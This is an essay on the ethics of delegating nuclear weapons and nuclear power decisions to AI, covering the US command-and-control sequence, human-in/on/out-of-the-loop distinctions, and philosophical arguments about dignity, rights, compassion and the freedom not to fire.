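# Human dignity and rights in delegating nuclear decisions to AI

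## Which nuclear decisions machines could take, and what dignity and rights mean

Delegating a nuclear decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a machine a judgement about nuclear weapons or nuclear power that people would otherwise make. The judgement may be as narrow as telling missile launches from stray heat signals, or as large as whether to fire. Some objections concern error, since machines make mistakes and a mistake with nuclear weapons could kill millions of people. Other objections are moral. Some critics hold that leaving such a decision to a machine wrongs people even when the machine gets the answer right, because it offends against their dignity or breaches their rights. The moral objections are the subject here, but error still bears on them, because anyone who believes that machines would make fewer mistakes will ask how many lives it is worth losing to protect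 dignity.

*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report on a workshop of thirty specialists, defines AI broadly as any computer system doing work that has traditionally needed human intelligence. This includes both software that follows fixed rules and neural networks, which find patterns in data and learn from them. The practical difference, according to Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), is that rule-based software gives the same answer every time, while a neural network's answer is hard to explain and may not repeat. The United States already uses rule-based software to combine warning data, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and is probably exploring machine learning, so the open question is how much further to go.

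### A nuclear alarm, step by step

Every nuclear-armed state has some form of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry or block an order to use nuclear weapons. The American version has over 250 components. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its governing requirement as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. This section follows the American sequence, much of which is public. Other states have different arrangements. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in India only a political council can authorise nuclear use.

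A person is *in the loop* if a machine cannot act until that person authorises it, and *on the loop* if the machine will act unless that person stops it. People are *out of the loop* if no person has any part. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 US Defense Department definition about selecting and engaging targets, but people now use the phrases for nearly any automated task. The phrases make sense only when applied to a specific task, because the same officer can be out of the loop when a satellite reports a flash of heat but in the loop when a missile is launched.

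A missile launched from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast takes about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Within roughly a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to warning centres on the ground. If the signal passes a preset threshold, software raises an alert by itself (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). People are out of the loop at this stage of detection, and few object, because no human eye could do the job. A neural network could take over sorting the signals and look for launch patterns that a simple threshold would miss.

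Next, warning teams assess the threat at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. According to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, the teams have until minute four to report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. By then software has merged the incoming data and begun to characterise the threat. The main safeguard is a rule of two sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the system draws on two independent sensors that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Saltini and colleagues go further and write that an alert goes out only when two such sensors agree.

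Knight-Boyle (2025) writes in *All the King's Weapons* that ground radars would detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, but Global Zero has officials notifying the president between minutes four and nine. If both are right, a president could start deliberating based on satellite data alone.

AI could combine the data faster and separate warheads from decoys, and Messmer thinks faster warning might give leaders more time. A person stays in the loop as long as an officer must personally report the level of confidence. If the machine's rating instead went up the chain of command unless an officer blocked it, the officer would be on the loop. If the rating went straight to the president, the officer would be out of the loop.

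When confidence is high enough, officials convene an emergency conference, usually adding more senior people until the president joins. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president from a book of strike options that planners and lawyers prepared long before. Knight-Boyle reports that one former military aide likened the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Software already displays options and their likely consequences. AI could also draft new options during the crisis. Human planners can now do this quickly only for small strikes, and the new options then go through a hurried legal review. The president is in the loop throughout, but whoever or whatever drafts the options has already made many of the choices before the president reads them.

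The decision itself belongs to the president alone. No law requires the president to consult anyone, and the president may wait for the missiles to land. The experts Knight-Boyle cites estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A machine could also take this step through *automatic retaliation*, a system that would launch a nuclear counterstrike under conditions people had set in advance, perhaps years earlier, without a new human decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control of this decision, though their wording varies.

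To send the order, the president confirms his or her identity with a code on a plastic card, and the command centre at the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. That can take as little as a minute. Saltini and colleagues write that pre-programmed systems compose the authenticated message once a person has decided, so machines already do much of this step, acting on a human order.

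The launch crews act last, checking the codes in the message against codes from a safe and then turning their keys. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Knight-Boyle explains that two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still fly if six of the ten officers refused. These missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine needs about fifteen minutes and reportedly the participation of four people. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. A government could replace the crews with a machine and still say truthfully that a human being had decided to launch, but it would have removed the last people with a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

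### Reactors, licences and staff

Civilian nuclear power involves different judgements, because nobody in a power station is deciding whether to kill. Operators run the reactor, diagnose faults and decide when to reduce power or shut down. Automatic equipment has long shut reactors down when a reading passes a set limit. AI could extend automation to less clear-cut cases, where readings conflict or a shutdown carries its own dangers.

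In licensing, a regulator studies a design and the firm that will operate it, then decides whether the risk to workers and neighbours is acceptable. AI might check the calculations, recommend a decision or even issue the licence. Licensing is slower than responding to a missile alarm, so there is usually time to question the AI's work. The hard part is the judgement, because whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what some people may impose on others.

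Nuclear plants also screen workers who will have access to sensitive areas and monitor them for signs of alcohol or drug use, distress or hostile intent. Software could combine door records, camera footage and behaviour reports into a warning that a particular worker is a danger. This is the civilian case in which a machine judges a named individual, who may lose their livelihood as a result.

### Advising, deciding under veto, deciding alone

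All these tasks allow three degrees of delegation. A machine may advise, so that nothing happens until a person acts on its output (human in the loop). It may decide subject to a veto, so that its output takes effect unless a person intervenes in time (human on the loop). Or it may decide alone (human out of the loop). "Decide" here means that the output triggers the next step without a human act, and does not imply that the machine has a mind.

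These distinctions are clearer on paper than in practice, where control tends to shift toward the machine. Messmer worries about people who have neither the time nor the information to challenge a machine's output. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop pointed to a considerable literature on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available signs that it is wrong. A president with eight minutes, one assessment and no way to check it may be in the loop only in name while the software decides. This problem motivates a more demanding standard, *meaningful human control*, which means control by a person with enough time, information and authority to judge and to refuse, not just to give formal approval. Governments have not agreed on what it requires, and Su and colleagues found little clarity about national positions on this phrase or on the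 loop terms.

### What people mean by dignity

Human dignity is the standing of each person as someone who may not be treated as a mere thing. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens by attributing it equally to everyone. People disagree about what else dignity means, and the word is used for at least three different ideas in arguments about machines and killing.

The oldest is the prohibition on treating a person merely as a thing. Immanuel Kant gave it its best-known form in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that things have a price and persons a dignity, and that we must never use a person merely as a means. A commander who kills a city's inhabitants only to put pressure on their government uses them in this way. An employer who dismisses a worker on a risk score and refuses to hear a reply does the same in a milder way. People can treat one another like this without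 the help of machines, and they have done so.

Another view is that a person whose life is at stake is owed a decision by someone who can grasp what killing means. A remark from the Federation of American Scientists workshop, that AI agents cannot feel the consequences of a nuclear attack, comes close to this. A machine without that understanding would not meet the requirement even if it chose exactly the targets a conscientious officer would have chosen. The idea is hard to apply to nuclear war, though, because planners select the targets in advance, the president picks an option from a list, and it is not obvious when anyone judges the people who will die.

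The remaining sense of dignity is a person's freedom to act as a moral agent: to weigh reasons, to refuse, and to answer for what they have done. Cortino and Murphy include something like it when they describe the human in the loop as the morally responsible decision-maker on lethal force. Software can erode this freedom by leaving an officer nothing to do but assent, and haste can erode it just as well. In a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, Ronald Reagan wondered how anyone could apply reason in six minutes to "a blip on a radar scope". If a machine gave a president better warning, and so more time to think, it might even increase this freedom.

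It matters whose dignity is in question. The complaints about being used as a thing and being judged by a machine belong mainly to the victims of a strike. Operators and leaders have a stake as agents, whether in a launch centre, a reactor control room or the White House. People exposed to the risk also have a stake. For nuclear weapons, they may be most of humanity, and for a reactor, they are the surrounding population. With luck, most of them will never be harmed. People disagree about whether imposing a danger on others can wrong them even if the danger never materialises, and much of the argument about nuclear weapons depends on the answer.

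### What a right adds

People have an interest in whatever makes their lives go better or worse. A right adds a duty that someone owes them. Suppose that cameras able to read workers' faces would make a nuclear plant slightly safer. If the workers' privacy were only an interest, the manager could weigh their discomfort against the gain in safety and do whatever is better overall. If they have a right to privacy, the manager must be able to justify the intrusion to them, and a slight overall gain may not be enough. Going ahead without a sufficient reason would wrong the workers as well as being poor policy, and they could complain on their own behalf and ask for a remedy. A right need not be absolute. Many people who take rights very seriously accept that a large enough catastrophe can override some of them, and the debate is then about how large it must be.

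Under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived" of life, and the law must protect everyone's right to life. The state must therefore not kill arbitrarily, which roughly means without lawful grounds or in an unjust or careless way. It must also protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats it did not create.

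Delegation can bring these duties into conflict. The duty to protect favours installing an automated assessment system if it would prevent a war that tired and frightened officers might start by mistake. But if the same system could also launch missiles at a city without anyone having weighed the reasons, the ban on arbitrary killing is a reason against it. In a reactor, both duties usually favour whatever arrangement keeps radiation from the public, and the harder conflicts are over the rights of the staff.

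There are four competing views on how to settle such conflicts. One is that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person killed, however accurate the machine is. Abolitionists reply that nuclear weapons violate human dignity whoever decides to use them, so keeping a human in control does not remove the violation. Defenders of automation argue that machines could save lives by making fewer or less deadly errors than people, and that this can justify letting them decide. The view closest to governments' declared policy is that people should make the decisions and machines should advise them.

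## The view that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, often begin by doubting that such weapons could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Engineers may one day solve that problem. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) advise campaigners to argue instead that, as a matter of principle, only humans should make life and death decisions on the battlefield, because this argument is less open to "technological fixes". The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus opposes even a hypothetical killer robot that follows the laws of war perfectly.

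Philosophers call objections of this kind deontological. They concern how one person may treat another, and they would stand even if machines killed fewer people by mistake. We can test a premise of such an objection by checking whether it would condemn things its supporters accept, and whether it makes sense when the weapon is a nuclear missile. Heller (2023) therefore goes too far in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* by claiming that nobody can rebut these objections because a reader simply accepts or rejects their premises.

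A loitering drone searches for anything that matches a description of its targets. In a nuclear war, planners would have chosen most of the targets long before, so a machine with launch authority would mostly decide whether and when to fire. Arguments about machines choosing their victims therefore have to be adapted for nuclear weapons to address the decision to fire at all.

### Grasping the value of a life

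Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, gave the dignity objection its best-known form. Heyns (2017) called the prospect "death by algorithm", and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A decision to kill respects a person's dignity only if whoever makes it can grasp the value of that person's life and weigh it in the case at hand.
2. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life, however accurate it is.
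3. So a person whom a machine decides to kill suffers a wrong beyond death itself, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed them.

Heyns wanted a human being to decide "afresh" each time force is used. According to *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, a survey of the debate by the computer scientist Sharkey (2019), Heyns thought that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary and so violates the right to life. He also thought that the people in whose name the machine kills lose something by giving up the chance to make a moral decision.

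Automatic retaliation is the clearest nuclear case. Suppose officials program a system to launch if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and receives no communication from the government. Years later it detects both conditions and launches. Nobody at that moment considers that millions of people are about to die. On Heyns's argument, each of them is wronged, and the surviving citizens of the retaliating state learn that a mass killing was carried out on their behalf without anyone deciding on it that day.

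Heller, a professor of international law, thinks this view misdescribes the machine. In his view an autonomous weapon only carries out rules that people wrote, so the people who programmed and deployed it made the decision to kill, and critics who attribute that decision to the machine are treating it as a person. He also points out that people already kill without recognising their victims. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see faces. Most American drone strikes, he writes, have hit unidentified men whose behaviour matched a pattern. During the Cold War the CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine whose sound matched that of a Soviet one. Heller argues that because states used these weapons for decades without much ethical protest, a lack of recognition cannot be what makes killing by a machine wrong.

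His point about programmers holds for responsibility, since officials who build an automatic retaliation system cannot blame the system. But it does not follow that they have made the decision Heyns asks for. They decided about an imagined attack, without knowing whether the real one would be an accident or whether the other side would still have a government willing to stop. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) ask whether programming a system in advance, when nobody can know its exact effects, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. The two seem different when a weapon may wait decades before it fires.

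The comparison with bombers is harder to answer. A defender of Heyns can say that high-altitude bombing also offends against dignity, and that a long history of tolerating it proves nothing. Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, partly agrees. She thinks these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but finds that other weapons do so too, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

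This reply is harder to defend for nuclear weapons, because a president who picks a strike option recognises none of the people it will kill. If respect requires attention to each victim as an individual, no large nuclear strike could meet the requirement, which is close to the abolitionists' position, and the argument gives no reason to prefer a human commander. A weaker premise would preserve the difference between the president and the machine by requiring only that someone understand, at least in general, what it means to kill a city full of people. A president can understand that and, on this view, a machine cannot. The weaker premise is more plausible, but it protects people less, since a president who is able to understand may not stop to do so.

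It is also unclear who suffers the indignity. Heller notes that the victim of a long-range attack cannot know whether a person or a machine fired. Someone killed in a nuclear explosion will never find out either. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey treats as the main critic of the dignity argument, would limit the term "dignity" to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated and the right not to be treated merely as a means. He denies that death by machine is humiliating in itself, but he accepts that unpredictable weapons could cause civilians such dread that living under them would violate their dignity. Nuclear missiles under human command also cause dread, so dignity in Birnbacher's sense would count against automation only if automation made the dread worse.

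### Justice as human reasoning

In a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that killing in war is just only if someone has judged that it is justified. Judging means considering the evidence, thinking about other ways to read it and reaching an informed opinion, and he holds that only a human being can do this as a responsible member of a legal system. On this view, even if a machine gave the same answers as a good judge, nobody would have done justice. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes Asaro: "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

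Asaro argues in part that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. Sharkey cites Asaro's example of a civilian who may have joined the fighting. Under Red Cross guidelines, such a person becomes a lawful target only if their actions do enough harm, cause it directly and are meant to help one side against the other. Applying this test requires judging how much harm is enough and how direct it must be.

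The roboticist Noel Sharkey draws a related distinction between an "easy" and a "hard" problem, which Amanda Sharkey's survey also describes. The easy problem, which software might manage, is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack near the school. A nuclear launch involves both. A program could calculate which warhead and detonation height over a missile base would kill the fewest people in the next town. Whether destroying the base is worth killing anyone in that town is a different sort of judgement, which depends partly on whether the war can still be stopped.

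*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) argues that critics exaggerate how much judgement the law demands. In Heller's view, the rules mostly depend on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or a white flag, and soldiers manage to obey them only because they are this simple. Machines may come to recognise objects better than people do. He admits exceptions, such as boys playing with toy guns. But his argument works best for tanks and infantry, and applies much less to a leader's decision about whether to destroy a command bunker underneath a city.

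The bigger difficulty for Asaro is how people would actually make the decision. If justice requires someone to compare different readings of the evidence, a president choosing from a prepared list within minutes barely meets that requirement, and Asaro's argument is an objection to much of present practice as well as to automation. One might also ask why careful judgement that many people reached in peacetime and wrote into a program should count for less than the rushed judgement of one frightened person.

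Asaro's defenders could answer that a court convicting people by formula would deny them a hearing, however wise the formula's designers had been. The analogy has some force, but a hearing matters mainly because the accused can speak, and the inhabitants of a targeted city get no hearing from a president either. So Asaro's argument shows that a machine's output is not a legal judgement, but not that the victims are owed such a judgement by whoever holds office when the alarm sounds.

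### Compassion

A soldier who has the right to kill an enemy may spare him out of pity. Many critics of autonomous weapons regard this as a protection that the law does not provide, and the UN Human Rights Committee has also raised machines' lack of compassion as a concern. The critics argue that people in war can sometimes hope for mercy, and that replacing soldiers with machines, which have none to give, takes this hope away. Heyns wrote that the target of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, "futile or not". That phrase distinguishes the claim that people are owed the chance of pity, even if it never comes, from the claim that pity saves lives.

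Heller offers evidence against the claim that pity saves many lives. Compassion cannot prevent a mistake, and he cites an estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentified targets. Compassion also often fails to prevent deliberate killing. Heller cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and statistics from Vietnam suggesting that about 90% of soldiers in combat shot at the enemy. A soldier who can refuse a criminal order can also obey it, whereas engineers might program a machine never to attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whatever its orders. Humans can feel pity, but they can also feel anger, fear and the wish for revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky, who have some sympathy for the argument from compassion, agree that its supporters must address this point.

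These figures come from ground wars, and nobody has comparable ones for nuclear launches. Distance should make pity weaker, since missile crews never see the people they would kill and the president sees symbols and numbers. They would have to imagine the victims to feel compassion. Anyone can learn what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so this is possible, but we can't rely on it.

The claim that people are owed a chance to appeal is stronger, because an appeal is still possible in a nuclear crisis. The people of a city cannot plead with a foreign president, but their government can call to say that the launch was an accident. A human leader can listen to an argument nobody expected and may believe it, while an automatic system can respond only to the messages its designers planned for.

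Critics doubt that the mere possibility of mercy matters much. Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander might in principle show mercy, if there is no real hope of it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, suggests that a human killer could even make things worse, because the victim dies knowing that someone could have spared them and chose not to. So it matters how likely a leader under attack is to take the call, which depends on the leader.

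### The freedom not to fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot Fascists, but a man in that state was simply a fellow creature. Michael Walzer discusses this and similar incidents in *Just and Unjust Wars* as cases of the "naked soldier". For Walzer, the refusal to shoot in such cases shows what it means to recognize an enemy's right to life.

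Leveringhaus takes up the same thought. What a killer robot lacks, he argues, is the ability to do otherwise, that is, not to shoot the target. He does not think that soldiers have a duty to spare lawful targets. It may sometimes be good to spare them, and he thinks that keeping someone at the trigger who is free to do so is essential to staying human in war. Shany and Shereshevsky, two law professors, turn this into an argument about both dignity and the structure of the law:

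1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets, but never oblige them to.
2. The freedom to hold back is part of what makes a soldier an agent, and it allows the person in the sights to believe that their fate is still open. Both belong to human dignity.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its program, which removes this freedom.
4. So using such weapons offends against dignity even if every single attack is lawful.

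This argument does not depend on soldiers being kind. Shany and Shereshevsky say that a soldier may hold back out of compassion, principle or whim, so Heller's figures on massacres do not weaken it. They also worry that, while armies have never attacked everything the law allows, machines that always did so could make war far more destructive without anyone breaking a rule.

Of the four arguments, this one applies most readily to nuclear weapons. A president who refused to launch could spare millions of people, while Orwell's refusal to shoot spared one. An ordinary battle offers thousands of chances for restraint, so many would remain even if machines removed some. In a nuclear launch, nearly all the chances for restraint fall to a few people within a few minutes.

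Retaliation makes the point especially clear. A government may threaten to answer any nuclear attack in kind, but the laws of war do not oblige it to carry out the threat. Once enemy warheads have landed, firing back cannot save the people they killed, and a leader might see no good reason to kill people in another country as well. An automatic system would fire anyway, which some supporters see as an advantage because an enemy may fear a threat more if nobody can withdraw it.

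Shany and Shereshevsky defend the freedom to hold back when the alarm is true. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile alarm as false in 1983, held back because he doubted the alarm, so his case is not an example of this freedom.

Heller objects that mercy also has victims. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army in which many soldiers behaved like this would lose the war, perhaps to an aggressor. Similarly, in a nuclear war, if a president declines to strike enemy missiles still in their silos, they may be used the next day. That is a serious reason to strike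 the missiles, but not to strike a city full of people who were never going to fire anything. The president can weigh that reason as well as any programmer could.

A president who is free to hold fire when the law permits a strike is also free to fire in a rage. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument defends only the freedom to hold fire. If missiles could be launched only when a president ordered it and a machine confirmed that an attack was under way, the president would be just as free to hold fire and less able to start a war by mistake. The argument therefore supports giving a human the power to refuse a launch, but it gives no reason to object to a machine having that power too.

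Shany and Shereshevsky consider a weapon programmed to imitate human behaviour by sometimes sparing a lawful target. They accept that such a weapon would weaken their legal argument, but are less sure how it would affect the argument about agency, since the mercy would itself be programmed. If a nuclear launch system withheld fire at random one time in ten, it could save many lives, but nobody would have chosen to save them. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a large enough reduction in harm might outweigh their argument.

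### The officers who turn the keys

Missile crews already act on a coded message without learning the reasons for it, and everything they see and do could be the same if a machine had made the decision and written the message. But at present they can assume that a president has considered the reasons for the order and can be held accountable for it. If a machine took the president's place, crews who obeyed would be serving as part of the machine, carrying out a decision that no person had made. The crews would be the only people left with a choice, but they would know so little about the reasons for the order that an officer who refused it would only be guessing that it was wrong.

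Shany and Shereshevsky base agency on the formal ability to choose, so they would probably say that these officers keep their agency as long as they can refuse to turn the key. They point out that courts hold soldiers responsible for war crimes even though soldiers are often under enormous pressure from comrades and superiors.

The freedom to refuse may be enough to protect the officer's own dignity, since anyone who refuses has at least not taken part. It does less for the people in the target area, because two crews can launch an American squadron's missiles even if most of the officers refuse. For this freedom to give potential victims some hope as well, refusals must be able to stop the launch.

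Anyone who takes the crews' dignity seriously should want them at least to know whether a human gave the order, and to be protected if they refuse an order that no human gave. Replacing the crews with machines would spare them such orders, but it would also take away their power to refuse.

### Where Shany and Shereshevsky draw the line

Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their argument to decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets but leave the attack to a person. They also use "meaningful human control" in a weaker sense than usual, to mean any arrangement in which a person in or on the loop can still intervene in the decision during the attack.

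Shany and Shereshevsky call the evidence that people defer to software mixed, but assume for the sake of argument that officers often do. One study they cite, by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had. But deference does not weaken their argument much, because commanders rely on the software to determine whether a target is lawful. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky care about is the commander's freedom to spare a target even after learning that it is lawful.

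Under this distinction, automatic retaliation is plainly forbidden. A system that merges the warning data and reports to the president that an attack is almost certain is permitted, because the president can believe the report and still decline to fire. A system that will launch in sixty seconds unless an officer cancels it is apparently also permitted, because the officer is on the loop.

The last result suggests that the line is too generous for nuclear weapons. Orwell could see the man's trousers, which gave him a reason to hold back that did not depend on anyone's report about the target. A president in a nuclear crisis may have only the information the software provides. If it leaves out a detail that would have made a person hesitate, the president is free to say no but has no particular reason to. Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that their argument never required a reason, and that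 doubts about whether people can check a system's accuracy are serious but separate. That reply is consistent, but it will only satisfy people who value the choice itself. Most people who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons probably also hope that person will think about whether to use them.

### A machine that behaves like a responsible soldier

The philosopher Leonard Kahn accepts that autonomous weapons raise a question of dignity but denies that they always violate it. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that an action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and keeps incidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine that meets these conditions acts as a responsible combatant would, which Kahn considers sufficient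 for basic respect.

Kahn supports the test with invented cases. In the first, Gamma, an officer on the just side of a war, needs to capture a position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, but Gamma also has advanced autonomous weapons that would not. Kahn thinks Gamma may use the machines. He then supposes that taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of non-combatants, and argues that Gamma must now use them. Finally, he adds a disciplined company of soldiers who would probably behave well, but not quite as well as the machines. Gamma must still send the machines if nothing else counts against doing so. In these cases, dignity is a reason to use autonomous weapons, and therefore a reason to develop them.

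Heyns and Asaro would object that a test that looks only at behaviour assumes they are wrong, since they believe that two outwardly identical killings can differ morally because of who decided on them. Kahn has a better answer than the test. He grants, for the sake of argument, that sending a machine to kill people expresses contempt for them, as if they were vermin in a derelict building. But he holds that the worst violations of dignity are those that damage a person's basic ability to direct their own life, as torture and slavery do. Kahn argues that killing civilians through carelessness belongs with these, while an attitude of contempt towards enemy soldiers does not by itself damage that ability. If we must choose which violation to prevent, we should prevent the careless killing of civilians because it is graver.

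This argument is persuasive where the choice is between careful machines and murderous soldiers, but less persuasive as an answer to Leveringhaus or to Shany and Shereshevsky. Responsible soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target, as Orwell did when he chose not to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran. A machine that attacked every time Kahn's four conditions were met would not behave as they do, so the conditions would not match his description of the test. Kahn could add a fifth condition about restraint, but then someone would have to specify in advance when to spare a lawful target, and it is hard to imagine a programmer anticipating a case like Orwell's.

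Kahn does not discuss nuclear weapons, and his cases carry over best to early warning. A machine that was better than people at telling a real attack from a false alarm would protect civilians in the way he has in mind, so by his reasoning dignity would be a reason to install it. Giving it the power to launch is a further step. Gamma has to send the machines because they do the fighting, but a president could use a machine's assessment and still make the decision.

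Kahn's conditions are partly too weak to govern a nuclear launch. They require an attacker to minimize incidental deaths but set no upper limit on them, so a strike on an important base might meet the conditions even if it killed a hundred thousand people nearby. They do rule out a deliberate attack on a city's population, whether a machine or a president orders it.

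## The view that nuclear weapons violate dignity whoever decides

Abolitionists, who want to eliminate nuclear weapons, believe that using one violates the dignity of the people it kills, whether a human or an AI gives the order. They think the debate over who should decide starts too late, after governments have already built weapons that can kill most of a city's people in a day and planned how to use them.

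The reasoning goes back to Kant's rule against treating persons merely as things, which an attacker plainly breaks by destroying a city to put pressure on its government. An attacker who aims at a missile base and kills people in a nearby town with blast and fallout gains nothing from those deaths, but still acts as if the townspeople's lives did not matter. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a speech in which the Italian MP Laura Boldrini objected that an autonomous weapon cannot tell a civilian from a combatant or an adult from a child. A nuclear explosion over a city cannot make those distinctions either, whoever ordered it.

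The argument is less convincing for some targets. A planner who regrets the deaths near a base and tries to limit them has not obviously treated anyone as worthless, and people routinely reason this way about conventional bombs. A small warhead used against a submarine in mid-ocean might kill only the crew. Abolitionists answer that nobody could count on the war stopping there. That may well be true, but it is an argument about risk, and they need it to condemn every use of nuclear weapons, not just attacks that kill civilians on a huge scale.

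### The treaty and the people already harmed

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021, puts the abolitionist view into law for the states that join it. They may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the parties do not use the word "dignity", but they call any use of the weapons "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". They also list deliberate detonation as a danger, alongside accident and miscalculation, whereas supporters of human control usually think of a deliberate human decision as the safeguard against the other two.

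Campaigners for the treaty mostly talk about what the weapons do to people. The best known of them, Setsuko Thurlow, survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13. Before the treaty's first review conference, in late 2026, she described injured people everywhere "desperately begging for water", according to Karim. Doctors make a related case for prevention. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke at the conference for IPPNW (2026), an international physicians' movement against nuclear war. She began with the principle that medicine turns to prevention when there is no cure. The movement applies this to nuclear weapons because no health service could cope with the casualties of an attack.

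The campaigners also speak for people whom nuclear weapons have harmed in peacetime. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and the parties recognise in the preamble that the harm has fallen disproportionately on indigenous peoples. Human officials chose the test sites. They had months to think about the people living downwind and often went ahead anyway, which casts doubt on the assumption that human deliberation protects human dignity.

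### The Holy See

The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, is a party to the treaty and objects both to nuclear weapons and to machines that decide to kill. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. Pope Francis went further in 2017 and condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. In 2024 he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

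His successor, Leo XIV, has kept to both positions. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes Leo's October 2026 statement that decisions about life and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". In the same month, a Vatican diplomat called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the "only lasting response" to their dangers, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons*.

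Archbishop Christophe El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the United Nations, discussed the two subjects together at the review conference on 30 November. He drew on Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026), criticises a political culture that puts military domination before the common good. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports his warning that fast, opaque and unpredictable software in nuclear command could cause miscalculation and leave people less time to exercise control. He added that deterrence assumes rational and predictable opponents, and that AI undermines this assumption and exposes deterrence's "inherent fragility".

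This uses a worry about AI to argue for abolition, but the argument depends on the software being as unpredictable as he fears. If AI made false alarms rarer and leaders better informed, deterrence might become less fragile, and the Holy See would have to rely on its older objection to the weapons themselves.

### What a machine could still take from the victims

If abolitionists are right that a human launch order already treats its victims as nothing, it is not obvious why anyone should mind a machine giving the order instead. The objection to the dignity argument goes like this:

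1. If delegating the decision wrongs the victims, it must take away something that a human decision would have given them.
2. According to Heyns, a human decision gives them consideration by someone who can grasp the value of their lives.
3. No human being considers any individual victim of a nuclear strike before ordering it.
4. So delegation takes nothing from the victims.

Someone can accept the third step and still resist the conclusion, because a leader can spare people without considering them one by one. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Truman's order protected the children in the next target city, though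 he could not have named any of them. Japan had just offered to surrender, which made it easier to stop, and Truman had already allowed the bombing of two cities. But a program told to continue until Japan accepted every term would not have felt his horror at killing more people.

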